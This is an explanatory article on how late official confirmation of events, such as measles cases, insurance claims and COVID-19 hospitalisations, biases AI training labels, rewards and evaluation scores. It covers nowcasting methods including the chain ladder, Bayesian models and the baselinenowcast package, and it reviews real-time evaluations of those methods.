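# Training and Evaluating AI Systems When Outcomes Are Officially Confirmed Late

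## How an event becomes an officially confirmed label

Machine-learning systems learn from labels, the recorded answers that developers want them to predict, and evaluators use labels to judge how well the systems do. Some labels have to wait for an institution. A health agency decides whether a rash was measles, a court decides whether a company broke the law, and a statistics office calculates how fast an economy grew. An official confirmation is a decision by an authorised institution that an event occurred and meets the relevant definition. It can come weeks or years after the event, and until then anyone who trains or tests an AI system on the outcome works from an incomplete record. The gaps are rarely random, because mild illnesses and cases in remote places tend to be recorded last, or never.

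*Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) points out that epidemiologists, insurers and economists all deal with events that have happened but are not yet known. The problem predates AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from these fields.

### One outbreak, stage by stage

In January 2025 measles broke out in Geze Gofa, a district in southern Ethiopia that has no hospital. Fekadu, Hassen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the dates in *Evaluation of measles outbreak response in Geze Gofa district, South Ethiopia region*. The first patient was probably a mother who fell ill on 4 January. Her symptoms were mild, she did not seek care, and nobody recorded her illness at the time. Then her three-year-old daughter developed a fever and a rash. The family took the girl to a health centre, where a health worker suspected measles and alerted the district office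 the same day.

Health workers searched for more cases. On 15 January suspected cases reached five, the national threshold for an outbreak, and the investigators treat this as the date of detection. The district office reported the outbreak to the zonal health authority a day later. For official confirmation, staff sent five blood samples to the national laboratory in Addis Ababa. The results arrived on the tenth day, and four were positive. The response team waited for these results before vaccinating, although the national guidelines also allow vaccination where cases have an epidemiological link. Investigators eventually listed 39 suspected and confirmed cases, three of which they found only by active searching.

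The last stage is later revision, which is easier to see in national statistics. At the end of 2009, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 61 measles cases for the year. After the states reconciled their records, the count was 71 (Adekoya and Roberts, 2013, *Comparison of Provisional with Final Notifiable Disease Case Counts*).

Other fields have the same stages under different names. A cardholder disputes a payment, and the bank confirms the fraud weeks after the transaction. A lender records a default only when a borrower's payments are overdue by a set period, commonly 90 days. A forecasting question about this year's measles cases is resolved, meaning its answer is fixed from a named source, when the health agency publishes the figure.

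### Dates, delays and F(d)

Reference time is when the event happened. Report time is when a record of it entered the dataset being used, and the reporting delay is report time minus reference time. The delay therefore depends on the dataset. For Geze Gofa, it is 12 days (4 to 16 January) in a register of notified outbreaks and about three weeks in a register that admits only laboratory-confirmed outbreaks.

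Reference time can be just as unclear. In US surveillance data, the "date of disease occurrence" may be the date of first symptoms, diagnosis, laboratory result or report, depending on the disease and the jurisdiction, according to CDC's *About Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions Data*. During the 2025 measles outbreak in west Texas, investigators who lacked a patient's date of rash worked down a list of substitutes ending with the report date, according to *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak*. Using a later date makes the delay look shorter. Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, found a median national delay for whooping cough of 40 days among cases dated by onset and 19 days among cases dated by laboratory result. Sometimes the dates do not exist.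 In South Sudan, Lako, Thon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, could reconstruct the timeline for only 9 of the 25 outbreaks that preceded a new recording system.

Delays vary from case to case, so analysts describe them with a distribution. Write D for the delay of a single event. Then

F(d) = P(D ≤ d, given that the event is eventually confirmed),

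which is the share of eventually confirmed events whose confirmation arrives within delay d. If hospitals report 30% of emergency visits on the day they happen, an example that CDC uses in an introduction to the subject, then F(0) = 0.3. F(d) always climbs to 1, because events that nobody will ever confirm are outside its denominator. A register can therefore have an excellent F(d) and still miss half of what happened.

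Suppose that N events from day t will eventually be confirmed. On a later day T, the data will contain, on average, N × F(T − t) of them. F is small for recent days, so their raw counts are too low. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) describes this bias for counts of new infections. Because of it, a curve of cases by date of onset tends to bend downwards at its right-hand end even when an epidemic is steady.

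The cause is right truncation, which means that today's data omit events that have not yet been reported. Truncation also distorts estimates of the reporting delay. *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims* (2026) states that an insurer sees a claim's delay only if it is no longer than the time since the claim arose. For claims that arose a week ago, every visible delay is a week or less, so averaging the visible delays makes reporting seem faster than it is.

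*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns against confusing right truncation with right censoring. With censoring, the analyst knows that the case exists and is waiting for the outcome, whereas with truncation the case is missing from the data. While the five blood samples from Geze Gofa were in the laboratory, a list of suspected patients would have held five censored entries, but a list of confirmed patients would have been empty, with no sign that any results were pending.

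A provisional label is the value a dataset currently assigns to an outcome, which later information may change. A mature label is the value after enough time has passed that further change is unlikely. Institutions must judge how long to wait, and they sometimes write the waiting period into their rules. The Government of Canada's *Guidance for the public health management of measles cases, contacts and outbreaks* requires at least 46 days to pass after the last patient's rash began before an outbreak is declared over, partly to allow for late reports.

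Backfill consists of late reports or labels that are added to the record of an earlier period. Because of backfill, the same table downloaded on two dates can hold different numbers for the same week. A vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date. An analyst needs the vintage from that date to determine what a model could have learned at the time. An analyst can also use a series of vintages to build a reporting triangle, which is a table of counts by reference time and delay. The cells for long delays in recent periods are still empty.

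### Late, absent, wrong and revised labels

A record can be incomplete or unreliable in four ways, and waiting fully fixes only one of them, lateness. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) treats reporting delay as an unusual censoring problem because the missing data eventually become available. The laboratory results from Geze Gofa, for example, arrived after a ten-day wait.

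Some labels never arrive. If investigators had not traced the outbreak backwards, no register would have recorded the mother's illness. CDC finalises its national figures about ten months after the end of the year, but its *About Annual Tables* still describes them as a likely underestimate, because doctors fail to recognise some cases and fail to report others. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) observe that lenders learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan, so they never get labels for the applicants they reject. Prati and de Faria treat delay and absence as separate properties of a data stream, which can have either or both, and note that researchers have explored the combination least.

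Delay can also leave a case without a confirmed label. According to CDC's *Chapter 7*, the measles chapter of its surveillance manual, laboratories can detect the virus for up to about ten days after the rash begins and the early antibody, IgM, for six to eight weeks. If no one takes a sample within those periods, the patient may never get a firm answer.

A label that has arrived can still be false. Measles is rare in the United States, so even a good antibody test will produce false positives there, some of them caused by other viruses such as parvovirus B19. The test can also miss measles in blood drawn within 72 hours of the rash, so CDC recommends a second sample in that situation. A false result will stay in the file until somebody checks it.

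Revised labels are those that the institution itself changes. Of the 67 conditions that Adekoya and Roberts compared, 59 had higher final than provisional counts for 2009, five had lower ones and three did not change. The median difference was 16.7%. Increases are expected when reports arrive late, but states also reclassify individual patients from "confirmed" or "probable" to "not a case". Pennsylvania's count of Lyme disease fell from 8,087 to 5,722. Waiting resolves this kind of revision if the institution eventually finalizes its counts, but it doesn't help when the definition changes. CDC now counts probable as well as confirmed cases of leprosy, while earlier tables included only confirmed ones, so the old and new figures are not comparable.

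Several of these faults can affect a single total. *Measles Resurgence in Bangladesh, 2026* (Kamrujiaman, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,161 suspected and 2,973 laboratory-confirmed measles cases in the month to 15 April 2026. The difference could be a mix of patients awaiting a result, untested patients and patients who had something else. Training a model on "confirmed" against "not confirmed" gives all three groups the same label.

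### What institutions add to ordinary delay

Some delay is physical, because a virus takes time to incubate and a sample takes time to travel by road, but institutions add more. For meningococcal disease, Jajosky and Groseclose found that the median time from laboratory result to national report was 2 days in one US state and 117 in another. Some of those medians must be based on only a few cases, but since the bacterium is the same in every state, much of the variation probably comes from how the states handle their reports.

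Definitions and thresholds determine which events can be counted. Ethiopia's threshold for a measles outbreak is five suspected cases, while US national reporting requires three linked ones, so a chain of four counts as an outbreak in the US but not yet in Ethiopia. A definition can also exclude real events. *Measles Without Rash During Acute Febrile Illness Surveillance in Tanzania, 2023–2024* reports that, among patients with fever, the World Health Organization's clinical criteria identified only 62% of laboratory-confirmed measles cases, largely because 30% of the confirmed patients had no recorded rash. A programme that tested only patients who met the criteria would never have labelled the rest as measles. Reporting rules also differ in how much proof they require. Canada's *National case definition* (2008) for measles allows national notification of confirmed cases only. CDC asked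 US states to report a case at first suspicion, but some waited for confirmation, which slowed the national figures, according to Jajosky and Groseclose.

Institutions also publish in batches. CDC publishes its *Notifiable Infectious Disease Data Tables* weekly in provisional form and annually in final form, and a year's running total can fall from one week to the next. Some states hold reports until the year is nearly over. The provisional data for 2009 showed no chlamydia cases for North Carolina, but the final data showed 41,045. A model trained on the provisional data, with that blank treated as a zero, would have learned that the state had no chlamydia.

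Backlogs lengthen the wait by amounts that are hard to predict. Adekoya and Roberts list staff leave, furloughs and turnover among the possible reasons for late counts. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 41 health emergencies in five countries and lists 129 bottlenecks reported by the officials involved. Laboratory confirmation was the most common, with 13. Backlogs also tend to grow when events surge, so F(d) can worsen just when people most want current figures.

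Health departments can also have discretion over which cases count as confirmed. During a large measles outbreak in the southwestern United States in 2025, fewer people agreed to testing, and officials could not link new patients to a laboratory-confirmed case as the definition required. North Carolina's health department attaches guidance from January 2026 to its case definition, *Measles (Rubeola)* (NCDHHS, 2013). The guidance offers a broader reading of "confirmed" for such outbreaks and makes its use optional. Two health departments could now follow the rules and still give the same patient different labels.

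Incentives can also influence dates that are open to interpretation, because an official whose performance is judged by an interval has a reason to prefer some dates to others. The review by Bochner and colleagues measured outbreaks against a target of seven days to detect, one to notify and seven to respond, using dates that came from the officials responsible for the response. It defines detection as the first record of the event in any system. By that definition, detection in Geze Gofa arguably happened when the girl visited the health centre, days before the fifth suspected case. Neither study suggests that anyone adjusted a date to look better.

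### Rewards, scores and counts

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between an AI system's decision and the label for that decision the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud and can last months or years in medicine. Developers and overseers usually keep working during this period, and they use provisional labels in three ways.

One use of a confirmed label is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions or answers and receives a number, the reward, for each. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. These adjustments depend only on the reward, so an incorrect reward trains the system to behave incorrectly.

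Another use is as a score in evaluation. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by sounding more or less confident than they are. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better.

The third is as a count, for instance of accidents or attacks, which people use to judge whether a danger is growing. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), a study of a database of political violence, warns that forecasters who treat the latest counts as complete will probably underestimate their uncertainty. AI incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI systems, also depend on late reports.

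A single delay in confirmation can distort the case count, the labels and the training rewards. Suppose 1,000 patients with suspected measles were all reported two weeks ago, and 200 of them will eventually test positive. If F(14) = 0.5, 100 positive results have arrived. If the data team records everyone else as "not measles", the count is half of what it should be. The other 100 true cases are fake negatives, recorded as negative only because confirmation has not arrived, and a system in training is rewarded for each one it classifies as "not measles".

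Evaluation on the provisional labels favors the wrong forecaster, even though the scoring rule is proper. A forecaster who gives every patient the correct probability, 20%, gets an average Brier score of 0.10 on these labels. A second forecaster who says 10% gets a better (lower) score of 0.09. On the mature labels, the first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.17, but by then the developer may already have chosen the second forecaster's model.

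## Estimating the events not yet reported

Correcting a count for late reports is easier than correcting a set of labels, because the analyst only has to estimate how many more confirmations will arrive, not which patients they will belong to. Statisticians call the corrected count a nowcast, which is an estimate of the final count for a recent period based on the reports received so far.

Without estimates of the events not yet reported, people can misread an epidemic while it is happening. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2020) describes how observers during Sweden's first wave of COVID-19 believed that deaths had levelled out at around 60 a day. When the reports were complete, more than two weeks later, the peak turned out to be close to 120. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) used hospital deaths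 in Brazil to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The estimate from records released on 23 November 2020 was below 1, which means a shrinking epidemic, but records released the following February showed that the epidemic had been growing.

### Four weeks of reports

Nowcasting starts from the reporting triangle. Suppose a health agency receives every report within two weeks of the event, and today is the end of week 4.

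| Week of event | Reports in the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 44 | 44 | 22 | 110 |
| 3 | 48 | 48 | not yet | 96 |
| 4 | 52 | not yet | not yet | 52 |

Same-week reports rose from 40 to 44, 48 and 52. They give a fairer comparison than the totals of 100, 110, 96 and 52, which make the outbreak look as if it has peaked and is collapsing. The older weeks' totals have had longer to collect late reports: three extra weeks for week 1, one for week 3 and none for week 4.

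To estimate the final totals, the analyst measures how much past weeks' counts grew as late reports came in. Events from weeks 1 to 3 had produced 40 + 44 + 48 = 132 reports by the end of the week in which they occurred and 80 + 88 + 96 = 264 one week later, a growth factor of 264/132 = 2. Over the following week, the count for weeks 1 and 2 grew from 168 to 210, a factor of 1.25. Week 3 has yet to go through the second increase, so its nowcast is 96 × 1.25 = 120. Week 4 has yet to go through either, so its nowcast is 52 × 2 × 1.25 = 130. The corrected series rises steadily from 100 to 110, 120 and 130.

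The growth factors are another way of writing F(d), the completeness of the record after delay d. Here F(0) = 1/(2 × 1.25) = 0.4 and F(1) = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Dividing week 4's count of 52 by its expected completeness of 0.4 gives 130 again.

### The chain ladder

This calculation comes from insurance. An insurer has to set money aside by a fixed date, usually 31 December, for accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported to it. Tarbell (1934), in *Incurred But Not Reported Claim Reserves*, took the previous year's late claims and scaled them by the change in the number of notices and in their average cost. Like the later chain ladder method, this uses past lateness as a guide to current lateness, but it does not use a triangle. Tarbell also pointed out that, for the slower lines of insurance, a reserve set as a fixed proportion of the claims already on the books is too low when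 business is growing and too high when it is shrinking.

The chain ladder is the general form of the four-week calculation. Let C(t, d) be the number of events from period t whose reports arrived within delay d, and let D be the longest delay. The growth factor from delay d to delay d + 1 is

g(d) = [sum of C(t, d + 1)] / [sum of C(t, d)],

where both sums run over the periods old enough to have both counts. If period t has reached delay k, its estimated final count is

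C(t, k) × g(k) × g(k + 1) × … × g(D − 1).

Each factor is a weighted average of the growth in individual periods, in which periods with more reports carry more weight.

The chain ladder method makes implicit assumptions despite its simple arithmetic, as *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) points out. *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) sets them out. Given everything known about a period so far, its expected next cumulative count must be its current count times g(d), with the same g(d) for every period. The periods must also be independent of one another. Mack proved that, under these conditions, the estimates of the factors and the final counts are right on average. A change in how an insurer handles claims can break the independence, because it affects several accident years at once.

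Mack also derived a standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. For one regular triangle of insurance claims, the standard error of the total reserve was 13%. For a less regular triangle of mortgage guarantee claims, it was 26% overall and 133% for the latest year, whose nowcast was based on a single early figure. These standard errors are valid only if the model is right, and Mack warned that they leave out the possibility that future claims will not develop as past ones did.

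### Why recent reports make delays look short

Estimating the delays first, from the share of all reports received so far that came at each delay, can make reporting look faster than it is. In the four-week example, 184 of the 358 reports came in the same week, 132 came one week later and 42 came two weeks later. This puts F(0) at 51%, when it is really 40%. With the wrong delays, the nowcasts for weeks 3 and 4 are about 109 and 101, which shows a slight decline instead of the steady rise.

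The error comes from right truncation, as it does with an insurer's recent claims. All 52 reports from week 4 have a delay of zero, and week 3 has no two-week delays yet, so the list over-represents short delays. The problem gets worse when events are increasing, because a larger share of them is recent. The chain ladder avoids it by calculating each factor only from periods with complete data for both of the delays it compares.

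Analysts who fit a delay distribution directly can correct for truncation in the likelihood, the formula that measures how well a candidate distribution explains the data. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, did so for cases of mpox, a viral disease. If p(d) is the probability of delay d, a report from period t that has arrived by today, T, contributes

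p(d) / F(T − t)

to the likelihood, instead of p(d) alone. The denominator is the probability that the report would be visible by now. In the four-week example, a same-week report from week 3 contributes 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which matches the 48 out of 96 in the table. One from week 4 contributes 0.4/0.4 = 1 whatever the delay distribution is, so week 4 correctly tells the analyst nothing about delays.

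The dates need checking too. In the mpox records, staff usually added the date of first symptoms after they had reported the case, but the database stored only the date of the case report, so the true delay for symptom dates was about two days longer than the recorded delay. When Overton and colleagues added the two days, the average bias of their nowcasts shrank, but the interval score, which also accounts for the width of the uncertainty ranges, got worse.

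### What Bayesian models add

A chain-ladder nowcast for the latest day depends heavily on the few reports for that day. A Bayesian model can combine the data with explicit prior assumptions, such as that the number of infections rarely triples overnight. It produces a probability distribution for every unknown quantity, including the final counts.

The truncation model in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, a typical example, treats the number of events from day t reported with delay d as a random count with average λ(t) × p(t, d). Here λ(t) is the expected number of events on day t, and p(t, d) is the probability that an event from that day is reported d days later. Both can change over time. The logarithm of λ(t) follows a random walk, meaning that each day's value equals the previous day's plus a random step. A very low first report for a single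 day therefore lowers that day's estimate only partly, because the random walk keeps it close to the estimates for neighbouring days.

The model describes reporting delays with a hazard, the chance that a still unreported event will be reported at the next opportunity. In the four-week example, the hazards are 0.4, then 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, then 1. The model can raise or lower all the hazards for events from a given week to account for faster or slower reporting. It can also adjust them by the weekday on which reports arrive.

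Reporting delays can vary greatly by weekday. baselinenowcast's *Modular workflow demonstration*, a tutorial for a software package, shows part of a reporting triangle of German COVID-19 hospitalisations as it stood on 1 August 2021. Of the 70 hospitalisations reported by then for Saturday 24 July, 31 had been reported on the day itself, compared with 8 of 49 for Sunday 25 July. A model with one delay distribution for all days would underestimate hospitalisations on an ordinary Sunday, which would look like a sudden improvement. For Swedish deaths, Altmejd and colleagues accounted for weekends by counting the delay in working days only.

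Altmejd and colleagues adapted a method from ecology to estimate the deaths not yet reported. An ecologist who traps animals day after day, without releasing them, can estimate the size of the population from how quickly the daily catch declines. The researchers treated the deaths on a given date as the population and each day's new reports as the catch. The model's central estimates were about as close to the truth as those of a simple benchmark, which added the average number of late reports from the previous two weeks to the deaths already reported. The model's uncertainty ranges were narrower than the benchmark's, and they were too narrow for dates five to eight days old.

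Flexible models of reporting delays help most when the delays are changing. NobBS, an established Bayesian method, uses one fixed delay distribution for its whole window of data. Hawryluk and colleagues replaced this with a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth surfaces, so that the pattern of counts across both time and delay could vary with the data. Their model fitted Brazil's shifting delays better than NobBS and compared well with the estimates of a small panel of epidemiologists.

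Analysts often estimate the counts, smooth them, and then feed them into a separate model of the reproduction number. *Generative Bayesian modeling* found that with long reporting delays, this smoothing can bias the estimates of both the counts and the reproduction number. Where the latest data are sparse, the estimate follows the prior, and a random walk prior centers today's estimate on yesterday's level. Fitting everything in a single model avoided conflicts between the assumptions of the separate steps.

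### Five steps in baselinenowcast

Many health departments lack both the staff and the computers for such models, and often just delete the most recent days from their charts. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents baselinenowcast, a free package for the statistical language R built for these departments. It extends the chain ladder to give each nowcast a measure of uncertainty, and works in five steps.

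1. Estimate the delay distribution. The package fills the empty cells of the triangle using ratios between columns, as in the four-week example, and then calculates the share of reports at each delay.
2. Make a point nowcast. It divides each period's current count by the share that should have arrived, with a correction for periods that have no reports yet, since multiplying zero by any growth factor leaves zero.
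3. Estimate the uncertainty from past errors. It goes back to earlier dates, hides whatever had not arrived by then, and repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. Draw many possible values for the missing reports. The draws centre on the point nowcast and have the spread found in step 3.
5. Add the reports that have already arrived to each draw. The result is a range of plausible final counts.

Step 3 adds a range of uncertainty, which the four-week calculation lacks. Suppose the analyst returns to the end of week 3, when week 2 had 88 reports. The method would have predicted 22 more, and 22 arrived, so the error was zero. If 30 had arrived, the error would have been 8. The package collects such errors over many past dates, separately for each horizon, which is the age of the period when the nowcast is made. It then fits a negative binomial distribution, a distribution for counts whose spread the analyst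 can widen to match the data. If past nowcasts at the same horizon have often had large errors, today's will have a wide range.

By default, the package uses a history three times as long as the maximum delay, so a maximum delay of 40 days requires 120 days of data. Each delay estimate uses half that number of periods, and the other half determines how many past nowcasts the package makes.

Step 5 only adds to the existing count, so the nowcast can't fall below it. This is a weakness where officials later withdraw reports.

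### Eight methods in daily use

Researchers usually test nowcasting methods on old data, for which the final counts are already known. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested eight methods in real time. Six came from academic groups, one from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, and one from the data team of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The organisers registered their evaluation plan publicly on 23 November 2021, a day after the study period began.

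Every day until 29 April 2022, each method estimated the number of hospitalisations for that day and the 28 days before it. Most teams did this for the whole country, the 16 states and seven age groups. The organisers scored the estimates against the data as they stood on 8 August 2022.

The teams estimated the seven-day hospitalisation incidence, which helped determine the level of pandemic restrictions. Officials counted each patient under the date the health authority registered the positive test. A person whose positive test was registered on Monday and who entered hospital the following week was added to Monday's figure, so the teams were partly predicting admissions that had not happened yet. The first published values included only 50–60% of the final number. After two weeks the share was around 85%, and even after 70 days more than 3% was missing.

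The government applied its thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people to the first published values, without correcting them. Same-day values included more than 75% of the final value in Bremen and less than 50% in Saxony. At those rates, a published value of 3 would mean a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

Teams submitted a central estimate with 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. To judge an interval, the organisers used the interval score:

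width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside,

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval. Suppose a 95% interval runs from 110 to 150 and the outcome is 155. The score is 40 + 40 × 5 = 240. A wider interval from 100 to 160 would have scored only 60. Lower is better, so the score punishes false confidence heavily and needless width mildly. The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines the scores of all the intervals with the error of the central estimate, and it is a proper scoring rule.

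All eight methods were much better than the uncorrected series. Over all horizons, most cut its WIS by roughly 80%, and the best one nationally, from a team in Ilmenau, cut it by about 90%. Unlike the others, it used the number of confirmed infections as well as early hospital reports.

The uncertainty ranges were less successful. Coverage is the share of final values that fall inside a method's intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be about 95%. The Ilmenau intervals came close to this at most horizons. A chain-ladder method from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) had good coverage for the latest few days but too little for older ones. The other six methods' intervals contained too few final values at every horizon, and for dates four weeks back, some contained only a few.

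Wolffram and colleagues point out that the Ilmenau and KIT methods both took their uncertainty from past nowcast errors, as baselinenowcast does. That probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the newspaper's method also based its intervals on past corrections and was still overconfident. A model from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich was also still overconfident after its team switched to past errors, although its coverage improved.

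The maximum delay each team assumed is a likelier common cause. Most teams assumed that no hospitalisations would be reported after about 40 days, while the Ilmenau team allowed 84. Reports kept arriving after 40 days, and most nowcasts ended up slightly too low. The intervals for the latest day were wide enough to cover this shortfall, but those for a day two weeks back were narrow enough for the final value to fall outside them. When the KIT team reran its method with a maximum of 80 days, its scores and coverage improved.

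The organisers also averaged each day's submissions into an ensemble. Nationally, it had the best scores for the latest four days, and it was almost never among the worst for any state or age group. It was also the most reliably available, because nearly every individual method had a technical failure on some day. But averaging can't remove an error that most members share, and most of them ignored very long delays.

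The ranking depended partly on which version of the data counted as the truth. The registered plan counted late reports for 259 days after the first day of the study, but for only 100 days after the last. The organisers later tried a rolling target, which counted only reports arriving within 40 days of each date. When they used this target and shortened the Ilmenau model's maximum delay to match, the model lost its lead and the ensemble was clearly best. Wolffram and colleagues concluded that the rolling target might have been the better choice from the beginning.

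### How the simple method compares

baselinenowcast grew out of the KIT method, and Johnson and colleagues first checked that the two agreed on the German data. They did not. The reason was a bug in the KIT code that affected its uncertainty estimates. Compared with the original code, the new package lowered the WIS by 12% nationally and by 9% across age groups.

Its 95% intervals contained 96% of the final values, and its 50% intervals contained 55%. The test was easier than the one in the real-time study, where coverage was much worse. It excluded reports that took more than 40 days, and it used cleaned data because nobody had systematically archived the daily versions of the triangle.

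Johnson and colleagues also tried the package on laboratory-confirmed norovirus, a stomach infection, in England in the winter of 2023/24. About 20% of the samples taken in a given week were still unreported when the week ended. The table shows WIS divided by the score of the package's standard version on the same data, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Data | Method | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
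| German COVID-19, by age group | Delays and uncertainty borrowed from national data | 1.14 |
| | Half as much history | 1.08 |
| | Twice as much history | 0.94 |
| | Each weekday estimated separately | 0.93 |
| English norovirus | Last week's counts repeated | 2.29 |
| | Each weekday separately, 11 weeks of history | 1.51 |
| | Each weekday separately, up to 56 weeks | 1.26 |
| | Bayesian model (epinowcast) | 0.89 |
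| | Generalised additive model | 0.65 |

The generalised additive model, which fits smooth curves to the counts and allows for weekday effects, was clearly better for norovirus. The Bayesian model was only slightly better than the chain ladder. On 14 January 2024 every method did poorly, apparently because unusually few reports had arrived for the two latest days.

Treating each weekday separately improved the estimates in Germany but worsened them in England. Getting enough Sundays means going back many weeks, and the norovirus delays had probably shifted over that time. Johnson and colleagues report 90% coverage for the standard version's 90% intervals for norovirus. For its 50% intervals, they report 69% coverage in one passage and 58% in another, and either figure means the intervals were too wide.

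### When the delay changes

All of these methods rely on past reporting delays. Suppose that, in the four-week example, 130 events again occur in week 4, but a backlog halves the share reported immediately, from 40% to 20%. The agency then receives 26 reports. The chain ladder multiplies them by 2.5 and gives a nowcast of 65, half the true number. The corrected series is 100, 110, 120, 65, so an outbreak that is still growing appears to have fallen sharply.

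The triangle doesn't show the mistake at this point, because 26 early reports could mean 65 events at the usual reporting speed or 130 at half that speed. The past errors in step 3 don't show it either. They come from weeks when reporting was normal, so the interval around 65 may be narrow despite the mistake.

The method also recovers slowly. Suppose that by the end of week 5 the agency has caught up and holds 104 reports for week 4, the usual 80%. The count for week 4 has therefore grown by a factor of 4, but the average over weeks 1 to 4 rises only from 2 to 2.33. If week 5 has 140 events and again only 20% are reported at once, the nowcast is about 82. Using a shorter history would help the method adapt faster but would make every nowcast noisier.

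The German teams met the same problem in November 2021, when overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports. Most methods gave values that were too low, and the organisers posted a warning about the disruption on their website. Nowcasts were also too low after the Easter weekend. One model then produced an enormous interval because the delays were shifting rapidly, which distorted the ensemble that averaged the models but not the one that used their median. In Bremen, officials removed a batch of apparently mistaken entries in January 2022, which left the earlier nowcasts too high.

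The average reporting delay can change even if every reporter works at the same speed. About 30% of the Swedish deaths on 2 April 2020 were in the statistics within two working days, but only about 10% of those on 18 May were. Altmejd and colleagues note that deaths in elderly care took longer to report than hospital deaths and seemed to be declining more slowly. That would increase the share of slow reports, which by itself would lengthen the average delay. Whatever the cause, applying the April percentage to the first two working days of reports for 18 May would have given an estimate of about a third of the true number.

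One defence is to use a second source of data. The Ilmenau model estimated hospitalisations from confirmed infections, so it depended less on how quickly hospitals reported. But it also required the share of infected people who go to hospital to stay constant. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, that share fell and the model's nowcasts were too high.

Another defence is to ask the people who run the reporting system about changes to it. Overton and colleagues learned from data staff that mpox tests would take an extra day to process from 30 June 2022, and that laboratories would stop processing them on Sundays soon afterwards. They lengthened the delays in the older records to match the new procedures before the triangle contained enough evidence of the change. Coverage of the 95% intervals rose from 91% to 94%, with most of the benefit in early July. This works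 only for changes that somebody knows about and is willing to disclose.

### The other conditions

A nowcast needs reporting delays that are stable or that change in ways the model can track. It also needs enough events and a known maximum delay, and the events must eventually be reported.

Nowcasts are less reliable when there are few events, because chance affects how many are reported early. Suppose each event independently has a 40% chance of an immediate report. With 130 events, chance alone gives the nowcast a typical error of about 11%. With five events, the error is about 55%, and each additional early report moves the estimate by 2.5 events. A register that records only a handful of serious AI incidents a month would have the same problem. Borrowing delays from a larger group can help if the groups have similar delays. In Germany, reports for children under five arrived faster than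 average, and using the national delays more than doubled the WIS for that age group, mainly because the nowcasts were too high.

Events must eventually be reported because a nowcast estimates how many will enter the data, which may be far fewer than happened. The mother in Geze Gofa whose measles went unrecorded would have been missing from any nowcast based on routine reports. If the share of missing events is constant, the trend stays intact, but the share can change. Early in England's mpox outbreak, more than 90% of case records included the date of first symptoms. The questionnaires that supplied this date then became optional, and by mid-July 2022 only around 50% of records included it. As the dates became scarcer, the nowcasts by symptom date were at first too high. When the share of records with a symptom date stabilised, the model extrapolated the apparent decline and its nowcasts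 became too low.

Finally, the analyst has to choose a maximum reporting delay, after which a period counts as complete. If 10% of reports arrive later than that, every nowcast will be about 10% too low. Comparing these nowcasts with older periods that include the very late reports will then show a decline that never happened. *Generative Bayesian modeling* recommends choosing a maximum long enough to cover nearly all delays and leaving out cases that exceed it. Recording those cases as if they had arrived at the maximum delay can bring back truncation bias, because only in older periods has enough time passed for them to arrive.

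## Official figures that are revised, redefined or never published

Official counts can fall when a hospital corrects a diagnosis or a health department deletes a mistaken entry. Most nowcasts don't allow for this and only model how late reports raise the count to its final value. Sometimes the institution changes what it is counting, and occasionally it never produces the figure.

### Counts that go down

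Downward revisions are common. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) examined 2,100 revisions to the death counts of US counties. Of these, 582 changed a count by more than two deaths, and 228 of those were reductions. Of the 61 revisions that exceeded 200 deaths, 57 were increases. The other four were reductions in Washington State, where officials had admitted errors in their reporting.

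*Development and implementation of a nowcasting method for the syndromic surveillance* (2025) allows for both upward and downward revisions. The method uses hospital diagnoses to estimate how many people in Germany entered hospital each week with a severe acute respiratory infection (SARI). It multiplies the latest figure by a factor based on how past figures changed, then adds a range of uncertainty. If hospitals only add patients, the share of the final figure already reported can't exceed 1, so the method models upward changes with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Where past figures also fell, it uses a mixture of distributions, which can give some probability to a final figure below the current one.

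In the first week after hospitalisation, the median figure was 79.4% of the value at five weeks, which the researchers treated as final. By the second week it had reached 95.1%. In the winter of 2024/25 the nowcasts were close to the final values, and the prediction intervals were well calibrated. This was a fairly easy test, because little was missing after two weeks.

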